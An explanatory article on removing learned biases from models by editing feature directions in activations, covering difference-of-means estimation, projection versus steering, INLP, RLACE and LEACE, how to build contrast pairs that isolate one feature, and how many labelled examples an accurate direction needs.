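# Correcting learned biases by editing feature directions in a model, and the shortage of labelled examples

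## How a bias in training data becomes a direction inside a model

A machine-learning model will pick up any property of its training examples that predicts the right answer, even one that should not decide it. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) works with two familiar cases. A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds may rely on the scenery behind the bird, and one that detects blond hair may rely on whether the face is a woman's. Editing feature directions is one way to correct such a bias in a trained model. Researchers estimate where the unwanted property shows up in the model's internal numbers and then suppress that part, often without retraining. To make the estimate, they usually need examples labelled for the property, and for some properties such examples are scarce.

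### Nurses, professors and surgeons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a deliberately extreme case. From a collection of online biographies they kept only male professors and female nurses, and on these they trained a classifier to tell the two professions apart. In such a training set "is this person a nurse?" and "is this person a woman?" have the same answer every time. A classifier that goes by profession gets every example right, and so does one that goes by gender. The two rules part company only over people who are missing from the training set:

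| Biography | In the training set? | Answer by profession | Answer by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | yes | professor | professor |
| Female nurse | yes | nurse | nurse |
| Male nurse | no | nurse | professor |
| Female professor | no | professor | nurse |

On a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9%. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 24.4%.

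Here, a learned bias is a model's reliance on a feature that predicted the right answer in training but should not decide the task. Whether a feature counts as a bias depends on what the model was meant to do. If the aim had been to sort biographies by gender, the same classifier would have been decent, and any reliance on profession would have been the bias. Marks and colleagues stress that such a signal is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it. The signal may predict the training labels perfectly, so a high score on more data of the same kind doesn't show that the model is free of the bias.

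A correlation can also be true of the world and still be unwanted in a decision. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A simple classifier that looked only at which words occur in the text recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, women would make up 11.6% of those it correctly found, so the classifier would widen the existing imbalance.

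De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text. The gaps between men and women shrank and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the classifiers had not needed these gender cues. For some occupations, though, large gaps remained. A second classifier, trained to predict gender from the cleaned text, was right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on data where random guessing would give 50%. Words such as "husband" and "women" still partly revealed gender, and too many other words correlate with it to delete them all. If a property such as gender cannot be removed from the text, the remaining option is to remove it from what the model computes from the text.

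### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. An activation is the list that a model computes for an input at one layer. It can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry (hundreds or thousands in a language model). A feature is a property of the input that the model may represent, such as past tense, politeness or the gender of the person described. A feature direction is a unit vector, an arrow of length one, along which activations differ when the feature differs.

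The idea that features have directions goes back to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on which other words appear near them in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News produces the analogy in the title.

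They then used this arithmetic to correct the bias. From ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", they computed ten difference vectors, which shared one dominant direction, g, though they were not parallel. For every word w that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along g, giving w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to length one. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word-vector quality hardly changed. The edit spared words like "queen", which are gendered by definition, so even this early correction depended on people to label those words. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

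They also considered the objection that word vectors merely reflect a biased society, so one should correct the society rather than the vectors. They answered that software built on the vectors can amplify the stereotypes, and that it should at least not do so. They conceded that the biased vectors might hold useful statistics for particular applications, but still recommended erring on the side of neutrality. A more technical problem emerged in 2019, when Gonen and Goldberg showed that a simple classifier could still recover the original gender associations from the edited vectors, as Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues recount in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022).

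According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, much as word vectors do. The strong version, that they represent all features this way, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as language models that lay out the days of the week in a circle. There is a great deal of evidence for the weak version, that they represent some features this way, including gender, sentiment and political leaning. But the weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

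Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only when one specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, shows how much the result depends on the definition of the feature. Simple classifiers trained on the network's activations told black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they told the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. Theory doesn't establish in advance that a direction exists, because the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only a network's final layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. Someone who wants to correct a bias would therefore need to check in each case whether it has a direction.

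### Finding a direction and editing along it

The simplest estimate of a feature direction is the difference of means. One runs the model on labelled examples, averages the activations of those with the feature, averages those without it, and subtracts:

r = (mean activation with the feature) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector p. Gupta and colleagues compute such differences within a single class, for instance between waterbirds photographed on water and on land. Because every picture shows a waterbird, whatever the model represents about waterbirds in general should roughly cancel, leaving the difference in background.

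With p in hand there are two common edits. Projection removes an activation's component along the direction:

h' = h − (p·h)p

Here h is the activation and p·h, the dot product, measures how far h extends along p. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction v while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

A made-up example shows how projection changes an activation and the model's score. Let the gender direction be p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let biography A have the activation h = (2, 1, 3). Then p·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, so projection subtracts 2p = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). This edited activation has a dot product of zero with p. Projection counts as a minimal edit because, of all the vectors with no component along p, this one is closest to the original. Suppose the model's last step computes a score by taking the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 0.5, 1). The edit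 lowers the score from 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 to 0.8 − 0.3 + 3 = 3.5, so the gender direction had contributed 2 points.

Steering with v = p and α = −2 would have done exactly the same to biography A. The difference appears with a biography B whose activation is (1, −2, 3), where p·h is −1:

| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.5 | 3 |
| Projection along p | 3.5 | 4 |
| Steering with α = −2 | 3.5 | 1 |

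Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so both scores fall by two and A stays 2.5 points ahead. Projection removes each activation's own component along p, which here reverses the order of the two. In a real network, steering can also change the order, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the numbers and recombine them. Correcting a learned bias usually means making the model stop responding to a feature, so projection suits that task. Steering is more suitable for pushing a model's behaviour one way, such as towards politeness.

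### Readable, used, corrected

Researchers need separate evidence to show that gender can be found in a model's activations, that the model's outputs depend on it, and that removing it will fix the model.

To test whether a feature is readable, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict the feature from activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it may be left over from earlier processing and never used by the rest of the network. The same can happen in the three-number example. If the scoring vector is replaced with (0.8, −0.6, 1), which is perpendicular to p, Biography A scores 4 both before and after the projection, though a probe could read gender from the unedited activation as easily as it could with the original scoring vector.

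Atticus Geiger and colleagues describe a complete network with this property in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network adds three numbers. For the input 2, 3, 4, its hidden layer holds 5 (the sum of the first two), 9 (the sum of all three) and 4 (the last one alone), and its output step gives weight only to the 9. A probe recovers the 5 and the 4 without error, but neither affects the output. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports that probes recovered little about the count from some parts of the middle layers, yet swapping in those parts' activations from another image changed the answer.

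To show that a model uses a feature, researchers therefore have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truthfulness probe this way on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The test covered only one model and one narrow task, though the ordering held when the researchers repeated it with other samples of the data.

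The same experiment shows that removing features a model uses does not necessarily correct its answers. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy had been 40% and did not rise. The removal made the model more likely to answer "False", but no more honest.

Whether an edit corrects a bias therefore depends on how the model behaves on the groups that the bias harmed. Gupta and colleagues report both gains and losses. On the bird photographs, projecting out a direction estimated separately for each layer raised worst-group accuracy from 62.5% to as much as 84.0%. On a set of face photographs, where the model had to recognise gender and the unwanted feature was age, the same procedure lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 51.0% or less. A gentler version, which used one direction taken from the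 best single layer, raised it to 79.7%. The edit that lowered accuracy presumably removed information needed to recognise gender.

For example, suppose someone estimates the gender direction from the training set of nurses and professors by taking the difference between the women's and men's average activations. Because all the women are nurses and all the men are professors, the result is identical to the difference between nurses and professors. Projecting it out would remove evidence of profession as well as gender. Separating the two requires examples of male nurses or female professors, which the training data lack, or pairs of texts that differ only in gender.

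This raises two questions that are harder to separate than they seem. The first is whether we can find and suppress the direction of an unwanted feature without damaging the rest of the model. The second is where to get labels that pick out only that feature.

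## Building labelled examples that isolate one feature

The claim that a model is biased towards long answers is too loose to test, because long answers often contain more correct information, and a model that scores them higher for that reason is working as intended. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim more precise for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones. Under its definition, length should make no difference to the score as long as correctness stays the same. A reward model may still score long answers higher on average, but length alone should never lead it to score a wrong answer above a right one.

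School mathematics suits this test because a solution can be made longer and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had a small language model attempt each of a set of problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, then asked the same model for a much longer version of the correct one. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the longer version. The test can reveal a bias in either direction, and some of the reward models favoured long answers while others penalised them.

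For hedging, "it should make no difference" would be the wrong target, because a hedge improves a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues wrote down a ranking instead. If r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an added expression of uncertainty, then a reward model that is capable of the task should satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Other features are partly a matter of taste, so their target has to come from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list-formatting pairs. By this standard, people mostly share the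 models' preference for lists, so it needs less correction.

### What makes a good pair

Once the bias has been stated in terms of one feature, the next step is to find examples in which only that feature varies. These are usually contrast pairs, two inputs that ideally differ only in that feature. Other differences can easily slip in. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining" as a typical sentiment pair. The sentences differ in mood, but also in the weather and in the word "not", and a difference of means over many such pairs would include all three differences.

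Researchers need to name both ends of the contrast they want to isolate. *From Stories to Features* (2026) gives the example of calm. If researchers compare calm texts with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, they largely get a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant. Comparing calm texts with anxious ones gives a narrower contrast. The paper's dataset consists of paired stories that share their setting, characters and course of events.

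Any differences that remain should vary in direction from pair to pair so that they cancel in the average. A difference that runs the same way in every pair will not cancel, however many pairs there are. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction computed from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man" changed the gender of the people in the generated images as well as their age. Adding an equal number of pairs with young men and old women would cancel the gender differences.

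### Templates

Hedging, answer position and length are cheap to label because a program can put them in. Fein and colleagues built their hedging pairs by filling two templates with the same answer. One begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other simply "The answer is". Nobody has to read the result to decide whether it hedges, since the program that added the phrase also records the label. For answer position, the program lists the options in the question and moves the correct one from first to last, while the reply stays word for word the same. (Making an active sentence passive, by contrast, means rebuilding it.)

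Templates hold nearly everything fixed, but any difference between them appears in every pair. The hedged template is seven words longer than the direct one, is in the first person, and always hedges with the same phrase. The resulting direction may therefore encode length to a small degree, and it may respond less to other hedges such as "perhaps" or "as far as I recall". *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) avoids the length problem with pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in a single word. However, these sentences are very unlike ordinary text, and the direction may reflect the two words as much as the emotions.

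Agreement with the user is just as easy to insert. The user suggests an answer, and one reply repeats it while the other gives a different answer. But the replies then differ in content, and one may be correct while the other is not. If most of the suggestions in the set were wrong, most of the agreeing replies would be wrong too, and the direction would mix agreement with error, so the set needs equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions.

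### Rewriting by a model

Length is harder to add with a template because padding has to fit the text around it, so Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite the solutions. They told it to explain more, go through each step thoroughly, add context and make each solution at least two to three times as long, while keeping the same final answer. The correct solutions grew from an average of 171 words to 477.

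These pairs hold the question and the answer fixed, but the longer solution also explains more. This matters if the goal is to stop a reward model from rewarding empty padding while it still rewards explanation, which would require pairs in which the extra words add no information. Lengthening an answer can also change other features. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the lengthened answer replaces plain words about exercise and health with "muscular fortification" and "cardiovascular system functionality", which adds jargon, another of the five features they were trying to separate.

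Models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o fixes typos in almost any rewrite. To measure the consequences, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should have close to zero effect on a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

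Reber and colleagues fix this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version, still free of typos, also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is zero, which is correct. Over the whole set, the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

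Double rewriting works only if the model makes the same unrequested changes in both directions, as it does when it corrects typos. If the model adds jargon when it lengthens a text but not when it shortens one, the jargon would remain as a difference between the paired texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for their pairs. Fein and colleagues compared an original solution with a single rewrite, so the model's rewriting habits could have affected their length direction, though the same model wrote both versions.

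When a model writes examples from scratch, the label records only what someone requested, so a person should check a sample. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) had a model write 500 short paragraphs for each of several stereotypes, such as people from some country always being late. Three annotators looked at 150 of them and marked 94.5% as biased. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.21. This is less alarming given that two people who each marked 94.5% of the paragraphs as biased at random would agree about 90% of the time, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. A more serious gap is that the annotators checked only the paragraphs meant to be biased, so their ratings don't establish whether the unbiased counterparts, also written by a model, were free of the stereotype.

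### Swapping words

Islam and colleagues also built pairs by changing one word in a fixed question. They trained a model to associate an invented place name with a single stereotype, then asked what people from that place "are considered" on the road. The other half of the pair was the same question about a real country chosen at random. Such a swap preserves the grammar and topic and barely changes the length, but it can change other associations along with the stereotype. Replacing Switzerland with Italy, for example, changes the language, climate and food as well as the reputation for driving. Using an invented name reduces this problem. Islam and colleagues also excluded real countries with a similar stereotype, because otherwise both questions in a pair would have evoked it.

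The two examples in a pair can differ by as little as one letter. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, built such pairs from multiple-choice questions in BBQ, a benchmark of social biases whose creators had already marked the stereotyped answers. In one question, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the model has to say who was driving. The text gives no clue, so the right choice is "Can't answer". For each kind of bias, the researchers made 300 pairs in which the question was identical and only the letter of the chosen answer differed.

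If the less stereotyped choice is usually "Can't answer", the direction will partly encode declining to answer. Avoiding this requires questions where the unstereotyped answer is a definite one, which BBQ also includes. If the less stereotyped choice tends to be option A, the direction will partly encode the letter, which shuffling the options prevents.

### Text that is already marked

The approach that takes the least work is to use natural text that somebody has already sorted. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged a model's activations over texts with the desired property and subtracted the average over general text. This is useful for properties without an obvious opposite, such as belonging to the fantasy genre. It relies on everything else about the texts varying independently and averaging out.

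Labelled examples often differ in more than the intended feature. Reber and colleagues give the example of a collection in which the negative reviews also have more typos. Comparing negative with positive reviews then measures both sentiment and typos, and collecting more reviews with the same pattern won't separate them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical unintended differences, and adds that some imbalance can remain even in a set that researchers have deliberately balanced.

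Length and list formatting are easy to label in natural text too, since a program can count words or detect bullet points, but even correctly labelled natural examples don't isolate the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. People may like lists, or better answers may tend to contain them. Natural examples can't separate these explanations, but pairs that present the same content with and without a list can.

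### What an imperfect label costs

A small calculation shows how a confounded set of examples spoils the correction. Let activations have two dimensions, with the unwanted feature (length, say) on axis 1 and an innocent one (careful explanation) on axis 2. All the positive examples are long and none of the negative ones are. Explanation is present in 90% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. The mean activations are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.3), so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). Dividing by its length, √1.36 ≈ 1.166, gives the unit vector p = (0.857, 0.514), which points about 31 degrees away from the axis it should lie on. Projection along p has the following effect:

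| Activation | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | (1, 0) | (0.265, −0.441) |
| Explanation only | (0, 1) | (−0.441, 0.735) |

Because the label is imperfect, the projection leaves a vector of length 0.514 in the first row, so 51% of the bias survives. In the second row, it removes a component of length 0.514 from a feature it should have left alone.

The projection can even create a bias. Suppose the model's last step reads only axis 2, so that explanation raises the score and length has no effect. After the edit, length lowers the score by 0.441 points. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes the same failure in a classifier that predicts profession without using gender. Projecting out a slanted gender direction makes its predictions depend on gender. The paper also shows that the problem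 isn't limited to differences of means. Even if gender features alone separate the examples perfectly, a probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between men and women will put some weight on profession if profession helps to separate the examples closest to the boundary. Further rounds of projection don't undo the mixing.

The share of the bias that survives is g/√(1 + g²), where g is the gap between the two percentages, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With a gap of 0.1, about 10% survives. With no gap, the direction is exactly right, even if the innocent feature is very common on both sides. The nurses and professors used by Marks and colleagues are the worst case, with a gap of 1, so 71% of the bias survives. The formula applies when the two features are perpendicular and move activations equally far. If the innocent feature moves them three times as far, a gap of 0.2 tilts the direction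 as much as 0.6 does here.

### Testing a set of pairs

Before using a set of pairs, it makes sense to train a simple classifier on properties that should not differ between the two sides, such as word count, typos, topic or the letter of the answer. If it does better than guessing on pairs it hasn't seen, the sides differ in something other than the feature. The hedging template fails this test because the hedged text is always longer. Starting the direct answer with "Here is my reply to your question" would add seven words and make the lengths equal. In the verbose rewrites, word count is the feature itself, so the classifier should be trained on other properties, such as the amount of jargon per hundred words.

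This test covers only the properties that someone thought to list. Reber and colleagues found that reading the pairs was good for confirming that the intended feature had changed, but worse for revealing other changes. For rewritten text, they suggest a check that needs no list. They have a model rewrite each text and then reverse the change, and they compare the reward model's scores for the results with its scores for the originals. When they did this for sentiment on a set of chatbot answers, the scores shifted, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

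## Estimating the direction and testing whether the model uses it

Different estimation methods can give different directions, even from the same clean set of labelled examples. The direction found by a probe can be far from the difference of means, and a direction that is excellent for detecting a feature can be a poor choice for removal.

### Detecting a feature and removing it

The most common probe is logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes

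P(feature present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The direction is the unit vector w/|w|.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reaches its direction by a formula. Let m be the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. LDA takes

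w = Σ⁻¹m

This direction gives the widest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the direction found by a logistic probe approaches this one as the number of examples grows.

An example with two-entry activations shows why this is a problem for editing. Suppose the feature adds 1 to the first entry and leaves the second alone, so m = (1, 0). Both entries also carry noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. LDA then returns a multiple of (1, −0.8), because the second entry helps to predict the noise in the first, and subtracting part of it makes the feature easier to detect. This direction is 39 degrees away from m. Projecting it out leaves a difference of (0.39, 0.49) between the class means, 62% of the original length.

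LDA also needs far more data than the difference of means. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and with fewer examples than entries it can't be inverted without a correction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares estimators in an idealised setting where the relation between the two halves of each pair is simple. In that setting, the mean difference recovers the true direction, and most alternatives often don't. A trained classifier may come close, but it can become less accurate when examples are few. The first principal component of the pair differences, another popular choice, is the direction in which those differences vary most, which may not be the direction they share.

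### Removing every linear trace

If one probe's direction leaves part of the feature behind, an obvious remedy is to train another probe on what is left. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, does this in a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the label.
2. Project every activation with P = I − wwᵀ/|w|², so that this classifier's weights give the same output for everything.
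3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when no classifier beats always guessing the commonest label.

After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Labelling took almost no work, because the researchers sorted words by how far their vectors lay along the difference between "he" and "she".

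The two-number example suggests why INLP needs so many rounds. Each round removes a direction that is good for detection, part of the feature survives, and the next round has to chase it. After two rounds in that example, nothing remains of the activation at all. Two years later, in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the loop with a contest between a projection and a classifier:

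max over P, min over θ, of Σₙ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label, and θ the weights of a classifier. For each candidate projection P, the inner step finds the classifier that best predicts the labels from the projected activations. The outer step picks the P for which this best classifier performs worst. Searching all projections is hard, so their method, RLACE, also allows matrices that remove a direction only partly. It alternates between small improvements to θ and P. There is no proof that this converges, though in their experiments it ended close to a true projection.

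They tested both methods on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, turned each biography into an activation. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right for 53.5% of the biographies.

| Edit | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% | 79.6% |
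| INLP | 50 | 52.0% | 71.3% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.2% | 79.2% |

Removing one well-chosen direction worked as well as removing fifty and lowered profession accuracy by less than a point. For squared loss, Ravfogel and colleagues derived the best single direction, which is the covariance between activation and label. For a yes-or-no label on centred data, this is the same direction as the difference of means. Under the same loss, INLP's first step instead uses the regression weights, which are the analogue of the LDA direction.

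The simplest estimator, the difference of means, therefore works well for removing a concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this on word vectors. A single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

Projection along the difference of means makes the class means equal, but it may change activations more than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the edit that hides the label from linear classifiers at the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no label it comes to

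h' = h − m · [mᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [mᵀΣ⁻¹m]

where μ is the mean activation and Σ is now the covariance over all examples together. The fraction measures how much of the feature h appears to contain, and it does so with the LDA direction. The edit then subtracts that amount along m. LEACE thus uses each direction for what it is good at.

In the two-number example, with classes of equal size centred on zero, plain projection sets the first entry to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second entry, which is the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the shared noise. The average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for projection. Labels with more than two values need more directions. The general formula first rescales activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It then removes all directions that covary with the labels and undoes the rescaling. Once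 m, μ and Σ have been computed, the edit runs on new text without labels.

The guarantee rests on three equivalent conditions: the classes have the same mean, activation and label have zero covariance, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. If the means are equal, any linear score w·h + b has the same average in both classes. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. Replacing every score with the common average therefore never increases the average loss, so a constant score, which carries no information about the label, does at least as well as any linear classifier.

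"Beat" here means achieving a lower loss, not a higher accuracy. Suppose three activations with the feature get scores of 0, 0 and 3, while three without it all get 1. Both averages are 1, yet a cut-off at 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also rank one class above the other more often than chance when the means are equal. The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. It also holds exactly only for the examples used in the formula, so a probe meant to test the edit should be trained and evaluated on new ones.

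SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, addresses features that are correlated with the task. It keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between activations and the task label, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains. It couldn't fix the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses, though, because gender and profession are the same label in that training set, and no edit can both remove and preserve the covariance with that label.

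### How many labels the estimate needs

A short derivation gives the number of examples needed to estimate the direction by the difference of means. Suppose each class has n independent examples, each activation has d entries with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the true class means are a distance δ apart.

Averaging n examples reduces the noise variance in each entry to σ²/n. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, which gives 2σ²/n per entry. Over d entries, the squared length of the error is about 2dσ²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the true difference and the error form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is therefore

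cos θ ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n)

With d = 4,096, δ = 10 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Feature's shift left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 67% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 0.995 | 10% |

Even at a cosine of 0.93, more than a third of the shift remains, as the last column (the sine of the angle) shows. Most of this remainder is perpendicular to the true direction. A later layer that reads exactly along the true direction would pick up only 14% of the original shift, while a layer that reads other directions could pick up more. Weak features need many more examples, because the necessary n grows with 1/δ². A cosine of 0.9 takes about 350 examples per class at δ = 10 and about 1,400 at δ = 5.

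The smaller class limits how accurate the estimated direction can be. With 50 examples in one class, the squared error can't fall below dσ²/50 and the cosine can't exceed 0.74, however many examples the other class has. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of an estimated direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples, and checks this on images, tables, text and combined text and images. The paper holds the concept examples fixed, and a typical concept in a widely used image collection has about 50. Adding comparison examples therefore makes the direction more repeatable, but doesn't remove the error that comes from having few concept examples.

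Real noise also varies much more in some entries than in others, and many entries vary together. The sum of the variances of all the entries, known as the trace of the covariance matrix, then replaces dσ². If most of the noise lies in a few directions and the feature lies along one of them, the right-angled triangle is no longer a good picture. n has to count independent examples, because a thousand sentences from five templates contain much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

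Pairing helps because the two halves of a contrast pair share most of their noise, which subtraction cancels. If the noise in the two halves has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the difference in means falls from 2dσ²/n to 2d(1 − ρ)σ²/n. With ρ = 0.9, 50 pairs give the same expected error as 500 unpaired examples per class.

Measurements on a real model roughly agree with this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model whose activations have 4,096 entries, and pairs that illustrate various chatbot behaviours. The thesis reports that, for most behaviours, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs, and that 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the small samples, because the 100 pairs are among the 500. Pure noise would give a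 cosine of about 0.45 in such a comparison. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.9 with the 500-pair direction corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction.

Splitting the examples into halves that share nothing avoids the overlap. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of r with each other, the direction from the full set has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the true one. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) applies such a split to emotions in a speech model, with different speakers in each half. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, so the direction from the full set would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the true one. However, "angry" from one half had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" from the other, a margin of only 0.05, so the direction hardly distinguished the two emotions. For "sad", the margin over the nearest other emotion was 0.58.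 Steering produced the intended emotion only where this margin was wide. When all the directions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices.

Agreement between estimates of a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions estimated from different sets of questions agreed moderately, with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering along them had no effect on behaviour. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction that agreed with none of the others still worked on a second set of questions.

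### Removing a feature to see whether the model misses it

A model may not use a feature even if the feature can be read from its representations. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how well the model still predicted words. They took their labels from two existing collections of grammatically annotated English text and trained on 100,000 words from them.

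Any removal damages a model somewhat, so for each property they also removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT got about 94% of the words right. (The words were visible in its input, which makes the task easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
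| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

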